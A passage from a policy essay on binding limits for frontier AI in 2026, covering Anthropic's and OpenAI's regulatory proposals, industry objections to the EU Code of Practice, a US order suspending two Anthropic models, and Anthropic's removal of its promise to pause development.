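By June 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about what the law should require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that disclosure was right while the form of the risks was unclear, but that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since shown that the risks are real. He compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that they should undergo technical testing, with the government able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

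The case for limits depends on who bears the risk. Passengers can refuse to fly, but someone who has never used a chatbot could still die in an epidemic that someone else started with a chatbot's help. Bommasani and colleagues similarly write that individuals cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society. Publishing a risk assessment does not give them a say in whether the company goes ahead with the model.

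Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal with the essay. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, to which most of SB 53 does not apply. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's models and its assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases.

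OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, goes less far. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's effect would therefore depend on how many evaluations CAISI could finish on time. If five companies each released a model every two months, it would have to finish 30 a year, or one about every 12 days.

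The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others signed the November letter urging EU leaders to use the AI Act's full powers. Uuk reports that the signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that nobody has agreed on how to measure what they would limit. Khan notes that there is no accepted measure of loss of control or of AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic's proposal would let the agency act when a company's assessment or an independent evaluator finds a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under one of its options, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would be unable to act if both the company and the evaluator missed a significant risk.

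Binding limits could also protect large companies from competition. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious rival. Exempting small developers only delays this burden until they grow.

### The government stops a model

On 12 June 2026, about two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

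Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

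The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours without a law on AI safety. That power would be valuable in a real emergency, and the episode also shows how disclosure could make it safer to use. In the EU, an official could cite the condition in the company's Model Report under which its safety argument would no longer hold. The company would then know which claim it had to defend.

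### The case that the duties already go too far

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also argued that it would "throttle" AI development, according to InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice*.

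A group of model providers had raised more specific objections while the Code was still a draft. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* asked for many changes, and the final Code includes some of them:

| What the companies wanted | What the final Code contains |
|---|---|
| Size bands instead of exact numbers of parameters | Exact numbers for the AI Office; bands for national authorities and downstream providers |
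| A general statement about testing instead of all tests and results | No results on the Model Documentation Form; detailed results in Model Reports |
| Removal of large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Outside evaluation always optional, and encouraged only in narrow circumstances | Required, with exceptions for "similarly safe or safer" models and failed searches for an evaluator |
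| Evaluators limited to querying the model through an ordinary software interface | Deeper access where appropriate |
| New evaluations after material changes, not every six months | Six-monthly updates to Model Reports for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The companies' legal argument is strongest on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model but does not mention outsiders, so the Code arguably adds a duty that the legislators left out. The companies called deep access for evaluators a "red line" because it could expose their models to theft. Theft is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

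The paper also objected that some measures would not work for open models. The second draft would have had providers use their licences to make customers evaluate systems built on the model. The companies called this impossible for open-source developers, who cannot supervise people they don't know. The objection is sound for duties after release, but testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them.

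Meta was free to refuse the Code, which is the simplest reply to the legal argument. But refusing has probably left it with more legal uncertainty than signing would have, because it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

On trade secrets, Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that the company can give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. They add that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The remaining cost, as a share of revenue, depends heavily on a company's size. If compliance took ten people at €200,000 each, the €2 million would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning €20 billion, but 10% for one earning €20 million.

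### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some scholars warn that disclosure can do harm through "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents instead of changing what they do. A law that enforces published promises, as SB 53 does, can also reward companies for promising little. A decision by Anthropic in February 2026 tests both concerns.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

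Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

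In the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

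Anthropic does not promise to delay in cases between these two situations. Suppose it had four close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four did would be 0.8^4, or 41%, so the second promise would probably not apply. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and the most detailed evidence is in confidential reports that only regulators can read.

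In the same revision, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must discuss an especially risky internal model within 30 days of identifying it. In effect, Anthropic replaced part of a limit with more disclosure, though regulators and rivals could still find the reports useful.

Publication made the change visible. Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic praised SB 53 in December 2025 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later the company openly dropped its promise to pause, with an explanation and a list of changes. Its page of policy versions offers marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not of 3.0. SB 53 could not prevent the change, because it lets companies revise their frameworks. The law may not have covered the promise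 at all, since Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its voluntary policy.

For 29 months, the promise may have made binding limits seem less urgent to officials. There is no direct evidence that it delayed a law, but the case shows that officials would have been wrong to be reassured by it.

The evidence that companies benefit from being vague is stronger. Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which also asks why anyone else should now make such a commitment. A rival that had never promised to pause could not be accused of breaking that promise. Anthropic's promise may have earned it trust while it lasted, but another company considering one would have to weigh that trust against the criticism.

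A better remedy than secrecy is to require every developer to meet the same minimum, so that a company does not lose by promising more than its rivals. Keeping the policy secret would have let Anthropic drop the pause without anyone noticing. Anthropic's reason for dropping it also supports a shared minimum, because if stopping alone puts one company at too great a disadvantage, the limit has to bind its rivals too.

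### Which documents would the proposed limits use?

Most of the proposed additions would use documents that companies already write:

| Addition | Documents it could use | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds set by government | Capability tiers in safety frameworks; test results in Model Reports | Agreed tests and a decision on how much risk is acceptable |
| Licensing or approval before release | Model Reports, system cards and outside evaluations | Reports that arrive early enough to study |
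| Mandatory audits | Safety frameworks and the company's dated records | A standard for judging the framework itself |
| Liability | Frameworks, system cards and incident reports, as evidence of what the company knew | A clear standard of care and a company able to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Model Reports and incident reports | Access for insurers and a way to estimate rare losses |

A threshold is easiest to enforce if a laboratory can test for it. American law, for example, limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Nobody can test a model for a one-in-10,000 annual chance of causing a pandemic, but a government could set a maximum failure rate for the safeguards against biological misuse. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks succeed, testers would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks and see them all fail. Real attackers learn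 from their failures, so a model that met this minimum requirement could still be unsafe.

Requiring approval before release would take a fairly small change to the EU's paperwork, but it would be a major shift of power from providers to officials. The EU could require the Model Report six weeks before release instead of on the day, and forbid release until officials approved it. Anthropic's proposal would instead let most releases go ahead, possibly with a licensing system for the evaluators.

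OpenAI objected to the AI provisions in a Massachusetts bill and recommended annual audits like those in Illinois instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Khan points out that the audits in OpenAI's federal proposal would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. She suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient one.

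Both companies accept some liability. OpenAI's proposal rules out a blanket exemption for severe harms, though Khan notes that it states this only as a principle. Anthropic's would not let a company escape liability under state law simply by complying with federal rules. Lawsuits can be powerful but slow. American tobacco companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years, but only in 1998, 34 years after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer.

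Bommasani and colleagues mention incentives for insurance as another way to make companies take account of harm to others. A compulsory policy would need a limit that insurers could pay. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium for €10 billion of cover would be €100 million. That is only a twentieth of what the company would earn by releasing early, so the premium alone would not change its decision. But the insurer, with €10 billion at stake, could refuse cover until it had seen the test results.

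Better incident reports would help with all of these. SB 53 counts theft of a model, or loss of control over one, as an incident only if it caused death or injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, drops that condition for both. Anthropic's proposal drops it for theft but keeps it for loss of control.

Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the new tests and evaluators are ready, SB 53 could disappear before its replacement works. She considers disclosure the easiest part to start quickly, because companies and legislators already have templates for it. Congress could begin with disclosure duties and let the state laws lapse only after the federal evaluator had completed, say, its first ten evaluations.
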